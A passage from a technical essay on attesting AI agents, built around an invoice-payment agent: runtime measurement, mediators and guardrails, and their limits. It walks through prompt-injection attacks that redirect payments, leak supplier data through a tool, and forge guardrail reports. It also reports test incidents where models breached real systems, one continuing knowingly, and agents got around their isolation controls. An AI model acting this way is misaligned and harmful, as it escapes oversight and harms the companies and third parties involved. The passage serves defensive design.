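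The runtime has to enforce all of this. Metere assumes that no attacker has compromised the runtime, and it doesn't require trusted hardware. Attestation could support that assumption by showing that the machine started an approved runtime. But a frozen list of tools doesn't freeze a remote tool's code or the agent's memory, and it has little effect if one of the permitted tools is a shell that can run anything.

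### Withdrawing credentials after a change

A company that needs more flexibility can let the agent change, but make it lose its access each time it does. Zhou's certificate, which ties access to the hash of a skills manifest, works this way. The difficulty is getting word of the change to the payments service before the agent uses its token again.

Surapani and colleagues argue for checking authority at every tool call, instead of relying on a broad credential the agent received at the start. For the invoice agent, this would mean sending fresh evidence with every payment order, so the service would detect the converter at the first payment after noon. However, each payment would need a new nonce, a new TPM signature and a response from the verifier.

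A TPM can achieve a similar result without contacting the service, because it can hold a key that works only while certain registers have chosen values. If the agent's private key sk is such a key, the TPM stops signing with it when the scaffold extends the register with the converter's digest. The agent still has its token but can't use it without sk, so the company has to approve the new register value before the agent can make another payment.

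A change to the code makes the key sk unusable immediately, but only if something measures the change. If the agent loads a tool without extending the register, or if its memory is corrupted, sk remains usable.

Approving changes also takes effort. The verifier can approve a reviewed converter automatically, so payments might stop for only a few seconds, but a person has to decide whether to approve an unknown tool. Metere expects frequent requests to lead to careless approvals, so the company should reserve human approval for changes that the verifier can't recognise.

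The company can also reduce the damage by giving the agent fewer credentials. *Who Governs the Machine?* recommends just-in-time access, which an agent receives for one task and loses when the task ends. An agent that holds a payment token only while paying an invoice would have no token when it installed the converter.

### Repeating attestation at intervals

Spina and colleagues recommend collecting runtime evidence throughout the agent's run, every 60 seconds by default, whether or not anyone has noticed a change. Their framework also lets a relying party request an immediate check. It is a draft from May 2026 by the MITRE Corporation, an American non-profit research organisation, and two security companies.

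The framework divides evidence into three layers: the processor and its firmware, the software images, and the running system. The third layer makes continuous attestation possible. Software inside the virtual machine hashes the tables that the kernel uses to handle system calls and interrupts, lists the kernel modules, and records which programs start and which network addresses they contact. An appraiser compares all of this with approved values and lists of permitted behaviour.

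Suppose one check runs at noon and the agent installs the converter five seconds later. The next check is at 12:01, so detection takes 55 seconds. If the converter is a compiled program, IMA's log has a new entry. If it is a Python script, IMA may miss it, but the appraiser can still notice that the agent has contacted an exchange-rate server that isn't on the list of permitted addresses.

The company chooses how strictly to treat unexpected behaviour. While it is working out what is normal, the appraiser can issue an alert and let payments continue. Once enforcement is on, the appraiser reports a failure and the payments service cancels the agent's credentials. Spina and colleagues recommend starting a replacement machine instead of repairing the failed one. They also treat a machine as failed if it sends no evidence for two intervals, since an attacker might otherwise avoid detection by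 blocking the reports.

The draft suggests a maximum lifetime of two to three intervals for credentials that depend on these checks. With the default setting, that is two to three minutes, so the invoice agent's five-minute token would last too long. An altered agent could still make many payments between two checks, so the token would also need its limit on total payments.

Repeated checks can also miss temporary changes. If an attacker alters a kernel table after one check and restores it before the next, both hashes match. IMA's log doesn't have this weakness, because it keeps a program's entry after the program ends. The checks also don't cover every kind of change. Spina and colleagues note that an attacker can attach code to kernel functions without altering the tables they hash, so a thorough check has to list those attachments separately. An attacker who changes only the payment limit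 in the agent's memory starts no new program and contacts no new address, and the framework explicitly excludes such attacks from its scope.

The kernel checks can involve gigabytes of memory, which is too much to send out every minute. The appraiser therefore runs inside the protected machine or right next to it, and sends only a signed result to the payments service. This keeps the company's data private, but the service has to rely on the appraiser's result. An appraiser with the wrong settings could approve an altered agent, so the draft recommends measuring those settings too. The working group plans an open-source reference implementation after the public review.

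### Attesting to the program's execution

A program can behave differently from its code even if none of its files have been altered. Suppose `read_invoice` uses a library with a memory flaw, and a supplier sends a file crafted to make the library write past the end of the memory reserved for the file's data. The extra bytes can replace the address the program jumps to next, so that it runs instructions the attacker chose while the launch-time measurement stays the same.

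#### Control-flow attestation

Control-flow attestation records the path a program takes through its code, including its jumps, function calls and returns. The verifier compares this record with the paths the program should be able to take. If the malformed invoice makes the agent jump from `read_invoice` into the middle of `send_payment`, the record contains a jump that the approved program never makes.

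*EXIA*, by Huang, Kao and colleagues, identifies several problems with this approach. The verifier has to observe many runs to learn which paths are normal. A detailed record takes more space, while a rough one makes verification less accurate. Many schemes also don't specify how the verifier should check the record.

The greater problem for the invoice agent is that an attacker may not need to change the path. The control loop might contain this test:

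```
if amount <= limit: send_payment(amount, account)
```

If the malformed invoice changes `limit` in memory from 500 to 50,000, a payment of 40,000 follows the same path through the program as an ordinary payment. Researchers call this a data-only attack. Data-flow attestation, which also records how values move through a program, can detect some of these attacks. According to Huang and colleagues, data-flow attestation usually requires special analysis tools or changes to the program, and its results are hard for outsiders to verify.

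Control-flow attestation works better for compiled programs than for scaffolds written in Python. The processor runs the Python interpreter, so a record of the processor's jumps describes the interpreter directly and the script only indirectly.

#### Attesting to inputs

Huang and colleagues presented EXIA at the NDSS security conference in February 2026 as an alternative to control-flow attestation. It records what enters the program instead of the path the program takes. All the attacks they consider begin with an unexpected write into the program's memory. If the verifier can confirm that the program received only the expected inputs, it doesn't need to examine each jump.

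On AMD SEV-SNP, EXIA runs at the highest privilege level inside the virtual machine, where a compromised application can't change its records. It copies each input into memory that the surrounding operating system can't alter, hashes it and only then passes it to the application. In simplified form, it updates a running value E like this:

```
E1 = H(E0 || H(input 1))
E2 = H(E1 || H(input 2))
```

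The verifier repeats the calculation on the inputs it expects. If its result matches E2 and the launch-time measurement is also correct, the application received only those two inputs, in that order. EXIA hashes each input before the application reads it, so a malicious input is recorded before it takes effect.

EXIA added 0.47% to the time needed to train a small language model with 124 million parameters, and between 0.29% and 1.38% to the time needed for common database operations. Some short tasks slowed down more, with a small image-recognition network taking up to 18.3% longer to run, depending on how many images it processed at once.

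The current version works only if the verifier knows every input. That is reasonable when a user sends private data to a program and checks the result, or when the program trains on a public dataset. But the invoice agent also receives replies from its model and data from its tools, none of which the payments service can predict. The company could install a gateway that records everything sent to the agent and calculates the expected value from that record. At noon, the gateway would record the converter as it arrived. If the company approved only the other inputs, the values would not match, and the company would learn that something unapproved had entered, but only after the agent had received the converter and possibly after a payment.

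The two values could match even if an input were harmful. If the company forwards a supplier's malformed invoice without noticing the problem, the invoice is an expected input, so both values include it. Huang and colleagues treat faults that legitimate inputs trigger as reliability problems, not security violations. That may suit a user who creates all the data, but invoices come from outsiders who may want to cheat the company.

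The responses would therefore handle the installation at noon quite differently:

| Response | When the change is detected or blocked | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Measure before loading | At the next report, up to five minutes later | A reference value for every permitted tool |
| Fix the tool set | Before the converter loads | A new session for every new tool |
| Withdraw credentials | At once if the key depends on the register; otherwise at the next payment check | No payments until someone or something approves the change |
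| Repeat attestation | Within about 60 seconds by default | Monitoring software, and lists of permitted behaviour to maintain |
| Control-flow attestation | When the verifier checks the record, if the converter creates an unusual path | Detailed records and a model of normal paths |
| EXIA | When the verifier compares the inputs | Knowledge of every input, and an application adapted to EXIA |

A service could combine several of these approaches. For example, fixed tools work well with repeated attestation because the appraiser has fewer legitimate changes to distinguish from attacks.

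### How often skills change their own code

A ban on changes would be impractical if ordinary tools had to modify themselves. *Dynamic Malicious Skills in Agentic AI* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether blocking edits to a skill's code would disrupt honest skills. The paper studied malicious skills whose code is harmless at first but whose instructions persuade the agent to insert malicious code.

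Researchers randomly selected 300 benign skills with Python code from an online marketplace. An agent called OpenHands, using the small language model Qwen3-8B, ran each skill, and the researchers hashed its code before and after. Only one skill's code changed. Its author had used a file path that worked only from a certain directory, and the agent repaired that line.

The researchers also searched the documentation of 15,067 skills that included scripts. They looked for paragraphs that contained a word such as "edit" or "update" and referred to the scripts, excluding paragraphs that prohibited changes. They read the resulting 133 candidates by hand. In 122, the changes were optional, such as for customisation or troubleshooting. The other 11 required the agent to edit files as part of the normal procedure. Eight of these needed only settings, such as an account name or an output folder,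 which the user could supply without changing the code. The last three had a separate folder meant for users to edit.

Finally, Chen and colleagues used the operating system's kernel to make the skills' folders read-only and repeated the 300 tasks. Every skill still completed its task, including the one whose code the agent had previously repaired. The attacks' success rate fell from 41.6% to zero. Telling the agent in its system prompt not to modify skills lowered the rate only to 21.4%.

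These results are good evidence that a company can make published skills immutable with little loss. The company would have to move account names and similar settings out of the code, which would also keep the measurement stable when those settings change. For the invoice agent, it could install a reviewed converter in a read-only folder, so the converter's digest would match its code throughout the session.

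The exact rate is less certain. With one change in 300 skills, the true rate could be almost 2%. The only change was a repair, and a more capable model might attempt repairs more often than Qwen3-8B did. The document search could also miss instructions that used different words or didn't mention the scripts in the same paragraph.

Read-only folders also don't stop an agent from copying a skill elsewhere, then changing and running the copy. Chen and colleagues added a monitor that blocks attempts to copy skill code. But an agent that can write programs could create a similar script without copying anything. The malicious instructions remain in the skill's documentation, and the agent may follow them in some other way.

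### Coding agents that write new programs

The study counted only changes to a skill's own code, not new scripts, edits to a user's project or changes to the agent's memory. A coding agent could leave all its skills untouched and still run hundreds of programs that didn't exist when the session began. It works by writing code, running it, reading the errors and trying again, so it could no longer do its job if the company prohibited this.

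Suppose that the invoice agent doesn't download a converter at noon but writes one. The scaffold can hash the new program P1 before running it and extend a register. If the first version fails, the agent writes P2, and the scaffold does the same again:

```
G1 = H(G0 || H(P1))
G2 = H(G1 || H(P2))
```

The log is tamper-evident. If someone deletes P1's entry or replaces its digest, recomputing the chain no longer gives G2. An investigator who has a copy of a program can confirm that the agent ran it and at what point in the sequence. The scaffold has to save the programs as well as their digests, because nobody can reconstruct a program from its digest.

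But the verifier has nothing to compare these digests with. A reference value exists only if someone reviewed the same program earlier, and the agent has only just written P1. The next time it writes a converter, it may choose a different variable name, which gives another digest. The verifier can either reject unknown digests, which means rejecting all of the agent's new programs, or accept them, in which case the digests have no effect on its decision.

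The verifier also can't assume that a program is safe just because an approved agent wrote it. Rashidi describes SecureVibeBench, a benchmark of 105 programming tasks based on real security flaws. Researchers tested five coding agents with five language models, and the best combination produced code that was both correct and secure only 23.8% of the time. Newer models may do better, but the agent may have read malicious instructions before it wrote the code.

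A measured scaffold could run every new program through an approved scanner and record the result next to the program's digest. The verifier would then know that P2 had passed the scan, even though nobody had reviewed it. The scanner would miss anything its developers hadn't thought to look for.

The log may also be incomplete. If P2 downloads and runs another program, the scaffold has measured P2 but not that program. To prevent this, the scaffold has to run new code in an environment where it can't start unmeasured programs or reach the network.

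Such restrictions are useful even when the code remains unknown. The scaffold could let P2 read an amount and return a number, but deny it access to the token, the private key and `send_payment`. The verifier would then need reference values for the restricted environment and the code that enforces it, but not for P2. A wrong exchange rate could still lead to a wrong payment, so the control loop would have to check P2's answer against the payment limit and an independent rate. The same reasoning extends to designs that leave the whole agent unmeasured and attest only to the software around it.

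## Measuring only a fixed wrapper around the agent

The company can put a small program, the mediator, between the invoice agent and everything outside it. The machine measures the mediator but not the agent. The mediator stays the same throughout the session and treats whatever the agent sends as if an attacker had written it. If the agent downloads a currency converter or rewrites its own control loop, the mediator's measurement is still correct, and the payment limit still applies.

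A mediator checks each request against its own rules before acting on it, which an enclave containing only `send_payment` does not do. The verifier learns which checks the agent's payments had to pass, but nothing about the agent itself.

### Conditions for a mediator

Security engineers have used this idea since the 1970s under the name "reference monitor". Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *Kairos*, repeat the classic requirements: the monitor must be tamper-proof, the system must invoke it every time, and it must be small enough for someone to validate. A mediator around an AI agent therefore has to meet three conditions:

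- The mediator sees every input, output and tool call.
- The agent has no other route to the outside.
- The agent can't alter the mediator.

A mediator that checks tool calls can miss what happens inside them. If the agent calls a tool that runs Python scripts, the mediator checks one call, but the script may open a dozen network connections. Hempel and colleagues therefore put their monitor, Kairos, at the edge of a small virtual machine that contains the whole agent. The agent can reach the outside only through a shared folder, the network and a terminal, so a script's network request reaches the monitor in the same form as a tool's. Monitoring adds about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 to each network request.

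*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) solves the same problem by running each command in a disposable copy of the file system and recording its system calls. A monitor keeps the command's changes and forwards its network requests only if a policy permits them. In the paper's example, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory over it and runs the same upload command again. The monitor allows the first upload and blocks the second. An attested version would have to measure the operating system's kernel, the tracing software, the network proxy and the code that interprets the system calls, because the method depends on all of them.

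A mediator that does less needs less code. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes an attested relay that forwards every message between an agent and its model's provider unaltered. If a relay rewrites messages, attestation shows only that the rewriting code ran, so someone has to review what that code does.

*Attestation is All You Need* warns that a hijacked agent could leak confidential data by hiding it in prompts to the hosted model, which travel over an encrypted connection that the network's owner has approved. Kairos decrypts and logs this traffic but lets it through, on the assumption that the model provider doesn't cooperate with the attacker. Running the model inside the protected environment would make that assumption unnecessary.

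Payments are easier to control than data. If only the mediator holds the token and the private key sk, the agent has nothing the payments service would accept. The agent could still use a hidden connection to leak the list of suppliers, but not to pay anyone.

The agent may be able to alter the mediator if both run in the same process. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a monitor that relies on Python's own objects to keep an agent away from its policy, but acknowledges that this doesn't isolate arbitrary Python code. Separate virtual machines give better protection, as do hardware privilege levels, which Omega uses to separate its policy checks from its agents.

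A fixed gate can also control how an agent changes itself. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) let agents propose new rules for their own behaviour. The agent's tools can't reach the gate, which tests each rule before making it permanent, by replaying earlier tasks where possible. Of 383 proposals that the gate rejected after replays, 211 had fixed the failure that prompted them but made something else worse. Tayebati and colleagues assume that the agent isn't trying to get around the gate. A payments service can't assume this about a stranger's agent, and it also needs evidence that the gate is running.

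### Proof-of-Guardrail

In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) attest to a mediator around agents that strangers use online. The mediator contains a guardrail, a program that checks what an agent reads, writes or does and blocks anything unacceptable. A developer can advertise a guardrail without running it. The project's website, Sahara AI's *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents, and What (Not) to Trust from It*, gives the fictional example of an investment assistant that supposedly checks its facts but whose prompt tells it to recommend the developer's own shares. Users can't discover this because the developer keeps the prompt private.

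Let g be the guardrail, f a public wrapper program that contains it, and A the developer's private agent. The protocol works as follows:

1. The developer loads f into a TEE, which records its measurement m.
2. The developer then gives A to f as a secret input, so m doesn't cover A.
3. A user sends an input x. The wrapper runs A, applies g to its output and intermediate steps, and obtains a response r.
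4. The wrapper requests a report that covers m and a hash of x and r, and sends the report to the user with the response.
5. The user checks the signature, compares m with the expected value for f, and recomputes the hash.

```
report = Sign(platform's key, m || H(x, r))
```

If the measurement m matches, the wrapper f was running. Anyone can read f's source and confirm that it requests a report only after g has checked the response. If the hash also matches, the report belongs to this response, so g must have checked it. The user doesn't need to know anything about the agent A, and the developer can rewrite A's prompts without changing m.

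#### The OpenClaw implementation

Jin and colleagues built a version for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run tools and answer messages on services such as Telegram. They used GPT-5.1 as its model and ran the agent in an AWS Nitro Enclave, so users have to trust Amazon.

The wrapper f is the whole enclave image, with a Linux kernel, Python, Node.js, other libraries and a start-up script, so a reviewer has a lot of code to validate. The start-up script isolates the enclave from the network, starts the proxies and launches OpenClaw. OpenClaw can reach a model only through a local server inside the enclave, which applies the guardrail g to all inputs, tool calls and outputs. If the model requests a script, the guardrail can examine the script's text, but this server doesn't monitor what the script does when it runs.

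In this version, the report covers the answer r but not the question x, which weakens the evidence. A dishonest developer could ask a harmless question, get a report on the answer "Yes, that is safe", and show it to a user who asked something else. The sample report on Sahara AI's website includes a timestamp, which would help a user reject old reports, but only a hash of both x and r ties the answer to the question.

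Sahara AI also instructs users to check only the digest of the application code. The report contains a digest of the full image as well, and a careful verifier should check both, because an altered kernel could interfere with the guardrail.

Llama Guard 3, one of the two guardrails that Jin and colleagues tested, is a language model that judges whether text is safe. The wrapper reaches it through OpenRouter, an outside service, so the attestation report shows that the wrapper sent the text to OpenRouter, but not which model judged it. Jin and colleagues let the verifier decide whether to trust such services.

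#### Tests and costs

Jin and colleagues simulated three attacks. Verification detected an altered line of guardrail code in 10 of 10 trials, an altered byte in the report in 100 of 100, and an altered response in 100 of 100. These results confirm that the hashes and signatures work, but the three attacks did not include any attempt to deceive the guardrail or bypass it from inside the enclave.

The other guardrail, Loki, extracts factual claims from a response and checks them by searching the web. The enclave slowed both guardrails and the agent by 25% to 38%:

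| Task | Without a TEE | In the enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 checks a text | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
| Agent answers, safety test | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
| Loki checks an answer | 16.0 s | 20.4 s | 28% |
| Agent answers, factual test | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |

Generating an attestation report took about 98 milliseconds and verifying it took 5. The choice of guardrail affects latency more than the enclave does, since the Loki guardrail takes 16 seconds even without an enclave.

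The enclave needed a server that costs $0.192 an hour (about $140 a month), while an ordinary server that can run OpenClaw costs $0.0104 an hour (about $8 a month). The enclave needs a larger machine because it keeps its entire operating system and software in memory. The extra cost is small for a company that pays invoices, but it may deter someone who runs a free chatbot.

### What a valid report doesn't rule out

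Jin and colleagues warn that their system proves that a guardrail ran, not that the response is safe. In their test, Llama Guard 3 missed 46 of every 100 unsafe texts (recall 0.54), and an agent could send any of those texts with a valid report. About four in ten of the guardrail's warnings were about safe texts (precision 0.59).

A dishonest developer can also look for the guardrail's weaknesses in advance. The guardrail has to be public so that users can tell what m stands for, which means the developer can run a private copy and rewrite misleading advice until it passes. Jin and colleagues recommend that users insist on guardrails that the research community considers best practice. That would exclude weak guardrails, but attackers would have more reason to study the few that everyone uses.

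Attackers can't get around a simple numerical rule in this way, because 700 exceeds a limit of 500 however the text is worded. A mediator that compares amounts with a limit is therefore much harder to bypass than one that judges the meaning of a text.

The most serious problem would be a flaw in f that let the unmeasured agent run commands inside the enclave. In the OpenClaw version, a small attestation server accepts a text, obtains a signed report on its hash and returns the report. An agent that could run commands might send this server a response r* that the guardrail had never seen:

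```
report = Sign(platform's key, m || H(r*))
```

The signature would be genuine, m would be correct because nobody had altered the image, and the hash would match. Jin's *ClawGuard* states that the assurance depends on nobody being able to run arbitrary commands inside the enclave, and leaves stronger restrictions to future work. That assumption is hard to meet for an agent whose purpose is to run tools.

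### Allowing only text from the developer

To reduce this risk, Jin and colleagues suggest that f should accept only non-executable material from the developer, such as prompts. This text could still influence the model but could not run as a program. The tools in f must not undo this restriction, as a shell tool would, because the developer can then use a prompt to tell the model to run any command.

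This restriction makes agents less useful. The invoice agent's developer could supply a system prompt and written instructions for foreign invoices, but not a currency converter. The converter would have to be part of f, so adding it would change m and require a new review. The company would still not need a new measurement when the prompt changes, which is probably the most frequent change. A coding agent would lose much more, because it could no longer run the programs it writes.

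The company could keep these abilities by giving the agent its own virtual machine, without access to the attestation server or any keys. The agent could then run any program, but its requests would still have to go through the mediator. Kairos separates the agent and the monitor in this way, but its monitor is unattested and runs on the host, which the payments service may not trust. The company would therefore have to move the monitor into a protected environment of its own, and the measurement would have to cover the software that keeps the agent separate.

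### A payment mediator for the invoice agent

Suppose the company runs the mediator F and the invoice agent in separate protected environments. The machine measures F, which generates the key pair and obtains the payment token. To make a payment, the agent sends F an amount and an account number. F then applies three checks:

```
if amount <= 500 and spent + amount <= 2000 and account in supplier_list:
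    spent = spent + amount
    sign the order with sk and send it
else:
    refuse
```

The measurement has to cover both limits. The supplier list changes more often, so F could accept any list that the finance department has signed.

F adds the amount to `spent` before it sends the order. If the connection then fails, F has no way to check whether the payment went through, so the amount has to stay in `spent`. Shivakumar and colleagues' monitor likewise counts a call against a usage limit before the tool runs and doesn't reverse the count if the call fails. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, releases a reserved amount only if signing fails, because a signed payment could still reach the network.

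F also has to process orders one at a time. If `spent` is 1,500 and two orders for 400 arrive together, each check might calculate 1,900 and pass, although the total would be 2,300.

If F keeps `spent` only in memory, a restart resets the total to zero. If F saves it to an ordinary disk, the host can restore an earlier copy. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) describes the same weakness in a one-time-password generator that runs in a TEE. If the generator keeps its counter in storage outside the TEE, an attacker can make it issue the same password twice. The payments service should therefore keep the running total for each token itself.

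#### Checking the recipient

A limit on the amount doesn't prevent small payments to the wrong account. Dongol considers an agent that pays emailed invoices and obeys any instructions hidden in them. The hidden instruction in one invoice is to change the payee to Mallory, and in another it is to make an additional payment to her. Dongol compares this agent with one that reads invoices but never obeys instructions in them. No invoice could make the second agent pay twice, so the additional payment counts as a violation of integrity. The changed payee doesn't, because an attacker could get the same result from the second agent by putting Mallory's name in the payee field.

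The invoice agent would therefore be at risk from false payees even if it ignored every planted instruction. F has to compare the account with a source the attacker doesn't control. A rule of this kind in *AgentCap* (2026) can permit a payment the user requested but reject a recipient that an attacker put in a document. The supplier list does the same for the invoice agent.

F can be stricter about payments that the company knows in advance, such as a fixed monthly rent. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) describes an operator who registers the hash of a document before the agent reads any outside material. The system then refuses to sign anything else, and it does not use a language model to make that decision.

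If another program signs the payment, F's approval must identify that exact payment. In a design from *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026), the approval contains a hash of the proposed payment, and the signer recomputes it before signing. The agent therefore can't get approval for one payment and submit another.

#### Refusing or holding a payment

New suppliers aren't on the list, so F would refuse legitimate payments to them. Hempel and colleagues measured how much such strictness can reduce task completion on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks, using GPT-4.1 as the agent. When Kairos refused every action that its policy couldn't approve, the agent completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks. When Kairos held doubtful actions for a second language model to judge, the agent completed 85.1%. Attacks succeeded in 2.7% of cases, compared with 47.0% without any defence. AgentDojo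 simulates its tools, so the experiments tested Kairos's decisions but not the isolation of its virtual machine.

Attackers can deceive the second model too, so Kairos never lets it override a rule that forbids an action. F could likewise refuse any payment above the limit and hold payments to unlisted accounts until an employee has checked them, while the agent continues with the other invoices.

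#### What the payments service learns

F's report answers some of the payments service's questions but not others:

| Question | What the report establishes |
|---|---|
| Which program checks the payments? | F, if its measurement matches a reviewed reference value |
| Did this order pass the checks? | Yes, if the order carries a valid signature and only F holds sk |
| Has the agent changed since it started? | Nothing, but the checks apply either way |
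| Which model, prompt and tools does the agent use? | Nothing |
| Does the company owe this money? | Nothing |
| Has the agent leaked any data? | Nothing, unless F controls every route out, including the connection to the model |

The payments service could enforce the amount limits without F, because it sees every order. F is more useful for checks that depend on information the service doesn't have, such as the supplier list or an employee's approval. F could also enforce one limit across several payments services, but it would then need a counter that the host can't reset.

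The agent can still waste money within these limits. If a planted note leads it to pay a listed supplier 400 for work nobody requested, F will sign the order.

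## What unaltered code tells a verifier about behaviour

If the first five premises hold, the payments service knows exactly which scaffold it is dealing with. It still needs the sixth premise, that this scaffold acts acceptably, and the measurement provides very little evidence for that.

### Three failures of an intact agent

A supplier's invoice for 400 says that payments must now go to a new account number, but the account belongs to a thief. `read_invoice` returns the text, and the control loop passes it to the model. The model requests `send_payment` with the new account number, and the loop makes the payment because 400 is below the limit. If the payments service requests a fresh report at that moment, every digest matches, because nobody has altered the loop, the tools, the prompt or the configuration.

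*Attestation is All You Need* calls an agent in this state a "hijacked authorized agent". It already has valid credentials, so the attacker doesn't need to steal any. The attacker can plant the text in any material the agent reads, including files in a shared project folder, files in a temporary directory on a multi-user machine, and the output of a compromised tool. A careful reviewer might have noticed that the loop checks the amount but not the recipient, and insisted on a list of suppliers, but no reviewer can foresee every sentence that might mislead the model.

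An approved configuration can also be wrong. Suppose the company wants a limit of 500 euros, and an employee enters `50000`, believing that the program counts in cents when it actually counts in whole euros. The reviewer sees the number the finance department asked for and approves the file, so its digest becomes the reference value. The agent can now pay 50,000 euros without human approval, and every report shows that it uses the approved file. If an administrator notices the mistake and corrects the file on the server, the digest changes and the agent fails attestation until the verifier accepts the new value.

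The third failure is the composition problem, in which tools that are each harmless become harmful together. Suppose the agent has two more approved tools. `lookup_supplier` reads the confidential list of suppliers' account numbers but can't send anything. `get_rate` sends a free-text query to an outside exchange-rate service but can't read any files. A planted instruction tells the agent to look up every supplier and put the account numbers in its next rate query. When the agent does so, the outside service receives the list. Removing either tool would have prevented this leak, but the manifest correctly lists both.

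*Who Governs the Machine?* argues that a company has to decide which tools an agent may use, which data it may process, and whether the two together stay within the assigned task. It says existing access systems weren't designed to evaluate such combinations as the agent works. Reviewing the combinations in advance is laborious, since ten tools form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. Attestation helps a little because it fixes the set of tools the reviewer has to consider.

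The company could restrict `get_rate` to three-letter currency codes. The agent could then no longer put arbitrary text in a query, but with about 180 currencies, each query could still carry about seven bits of information. A 20-digit account number would fit into nine queries. The control loop would also have to limit the number of queries, or block them once the agent has read the supplier list.

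### Uncertainty from a hosted model

The decision to pay the thief came from the invoice agent's model, which runs on another firm's servers. If the provider puts a new version behind the same name, the scaffold's hash doesn't change, but the new version may follow planted instructions that the old one ignored. Any test results the reviewer got with the old version would no longer describe the agent.

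If the company hosted the model locally, it could hash the weights to identify the exact version, but the hash would not show how that version behaves. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of cryptographic tools for AI, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) distinguish proof that a particular model produced an answer, which trusted hardware or cryptography can supply, from evidence that the model is trustworthy. They write that a hash of the weights gives hardly any assurance of trustworthiness, and that there is no generally effective way to detect a backdoor that someone introduced during training.

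Reviewers also can't inspect weights as they would a program, because weights have no source code that describes what the model will do. Allen and colleagues add that training usually involves randomness, so even someone with the complete training data and procedure can't feasibly check the weights by retraining the model. The third premise, which requires reviewed code behind the reference value, therefore has no real equivalent for the model.

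### The 2026 test incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) shows that these limits matter in practice. The report, published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found the incidents in six of them. The prompt described the test as a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the partner whose test environment it was using. The models therefore mistook real systems for part of the exercise, at least at first.

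Anthropic doesn't discuss attestation, so what it would have reported is a matter of inference. The answer depends on what the machines measured and where the reference values came from:

| What the machines measured | Probable result |
|---|---|
| The scaffold and its prompt | Match, because the prompt was the intended one |
| The network settings, with reference values copied from the set-up in use | Match, because the mistake was already in the reference values |
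| The network settings, with reference values from a separately reviewed, isolated set-up | Mismatch, if the mistake was in those settings |
| Nothing outside the test machines, although a firewall elsewhere controlled access | No information about the connection |

Attestation could have caught the problem only if someone had first specified the isolated network correctly and measured the part that differed. Trying to reach an outside address would have been a more direct test. Anthropic says that carefully validating all internet access before the tests and monitoring the logs during them would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

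In these incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached real systems and continued. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility but persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. An internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic cautions that this was not a controlled comparison, and the scenarios differed. Even so, a verifier that knew only the scaffold and prompt would have had little basis for predicting which model would stop.

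In the other incident, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, in July. OPAQUE (2026) cited the breach when announcing TRACE, its format for runtime evidence. The company, which sells such evidence, argued that written policies and sandbox configurations don't prove which controls stayed in force or what a system did. OPAQUE didn't explain in the announcement what a TRACE record of the breach would have contained.

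According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were running with reduced safeguards and got around the controls meant to isolate them. A launch-time report would probably have matched, because OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on purpose, though this is again an inference. The report would have accurately described an approved test set-up, but it could not have shown that the isolation had an undiscovered weakness.

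Evidence collected during the run might have alerted OpenAI earlier by recording unexpected programs or connections, if it had covered the shared infrastructure as well as the agents' own machines. That supports OPAQUE's general point about sandbox configurations. But a record doesn't block anything unless another component acts on it in time, and agents that compromise the recording software can falsify later entries. Hugging Face could not have protected itself by asking for a report either, because an intruder who gets around access controls doesn't have to present one.

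Attestation could have had a more modest use in both cases. Anthropic's models ran without the classifiers and monitoring that accompany its public releases, and the company believes those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. A network gateway that checked attestation could have admitted only agents with the production safeguards and refused the test versions. This would have helped only if every connection went through the gateway and the gateway was secure.

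### Semantic remote attestation

Long before there were AI agents, Haldar, Chandra and Franz objected in *Semantic Remote Attestation* (2004) that a verifier wants to know whether a program follows a security policy but learns only which program is running. They also pointed out that the list of reference values grows exponentially when users can install patches in any combination.

Their alternative relies on a language virtual machine, the software layer that runs programs written in languages such as Java. (This differs from a confidential virtual machine, which imitates a whole computer.) The verifier still checks the hashes of the virtual machine and its standard libraries. The virtual machine then checks the application on the verifier's behalf and reports the result. It can inspect the application's structure before the application runs, observe the application while it runs, or run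 a test that the verifier sends.

Haldar and colleagues built two examples, one of them for a file-sharing network. Members could lie about their address or which files they had, and attackers could use such lies to flood a victim with traffic. The verifier sent a small program, the protocol watcher, to each member's virtual machine. The watcher compared the address in each outgoing announcement with the machine's real address and confirmed that any file the member offered existed. It worked with any application that used the protocol, whatever its hash. Sending 5,000 messages took 9.5 to 10.2 seconds with or without the watcher.

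The other example was a volunteer project that searches for large prime numbers. Its server sent each volunteer's machine a test of speed and arithmetic accuracy, then used the results to decide what work to assign. An evaluation partner could run a connection test on a supposedly isolated machine in the same way and return an attested result. The prototype had no trusted hardware, so its evidence depended on the operating system.

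For the invoice agent, the payments service could supply a watcher that compares every outgoing order with the payment limit and the supplier list. The company could then use any scaffold that ran on the approved virtual machine. The watcher would block the payment to the thief's account. It couldn't check whether the model had understood an invoice correctly, because that isn't visible in the program's structure or in the form of an order. Haldar and colleagues acknowledge that few existing program analyses covered the properties that matter to a remote server. They suggest information-flow analysis, which traces where confidential data can go and would be relevant to the leak through `get_rate`. But a language model makes this analysis crude. Anything in the prompt may influence anything in the reply, so once the model has read the supplier list, the analysis has to treat all its later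 output as confidential.

### Property-based attestation

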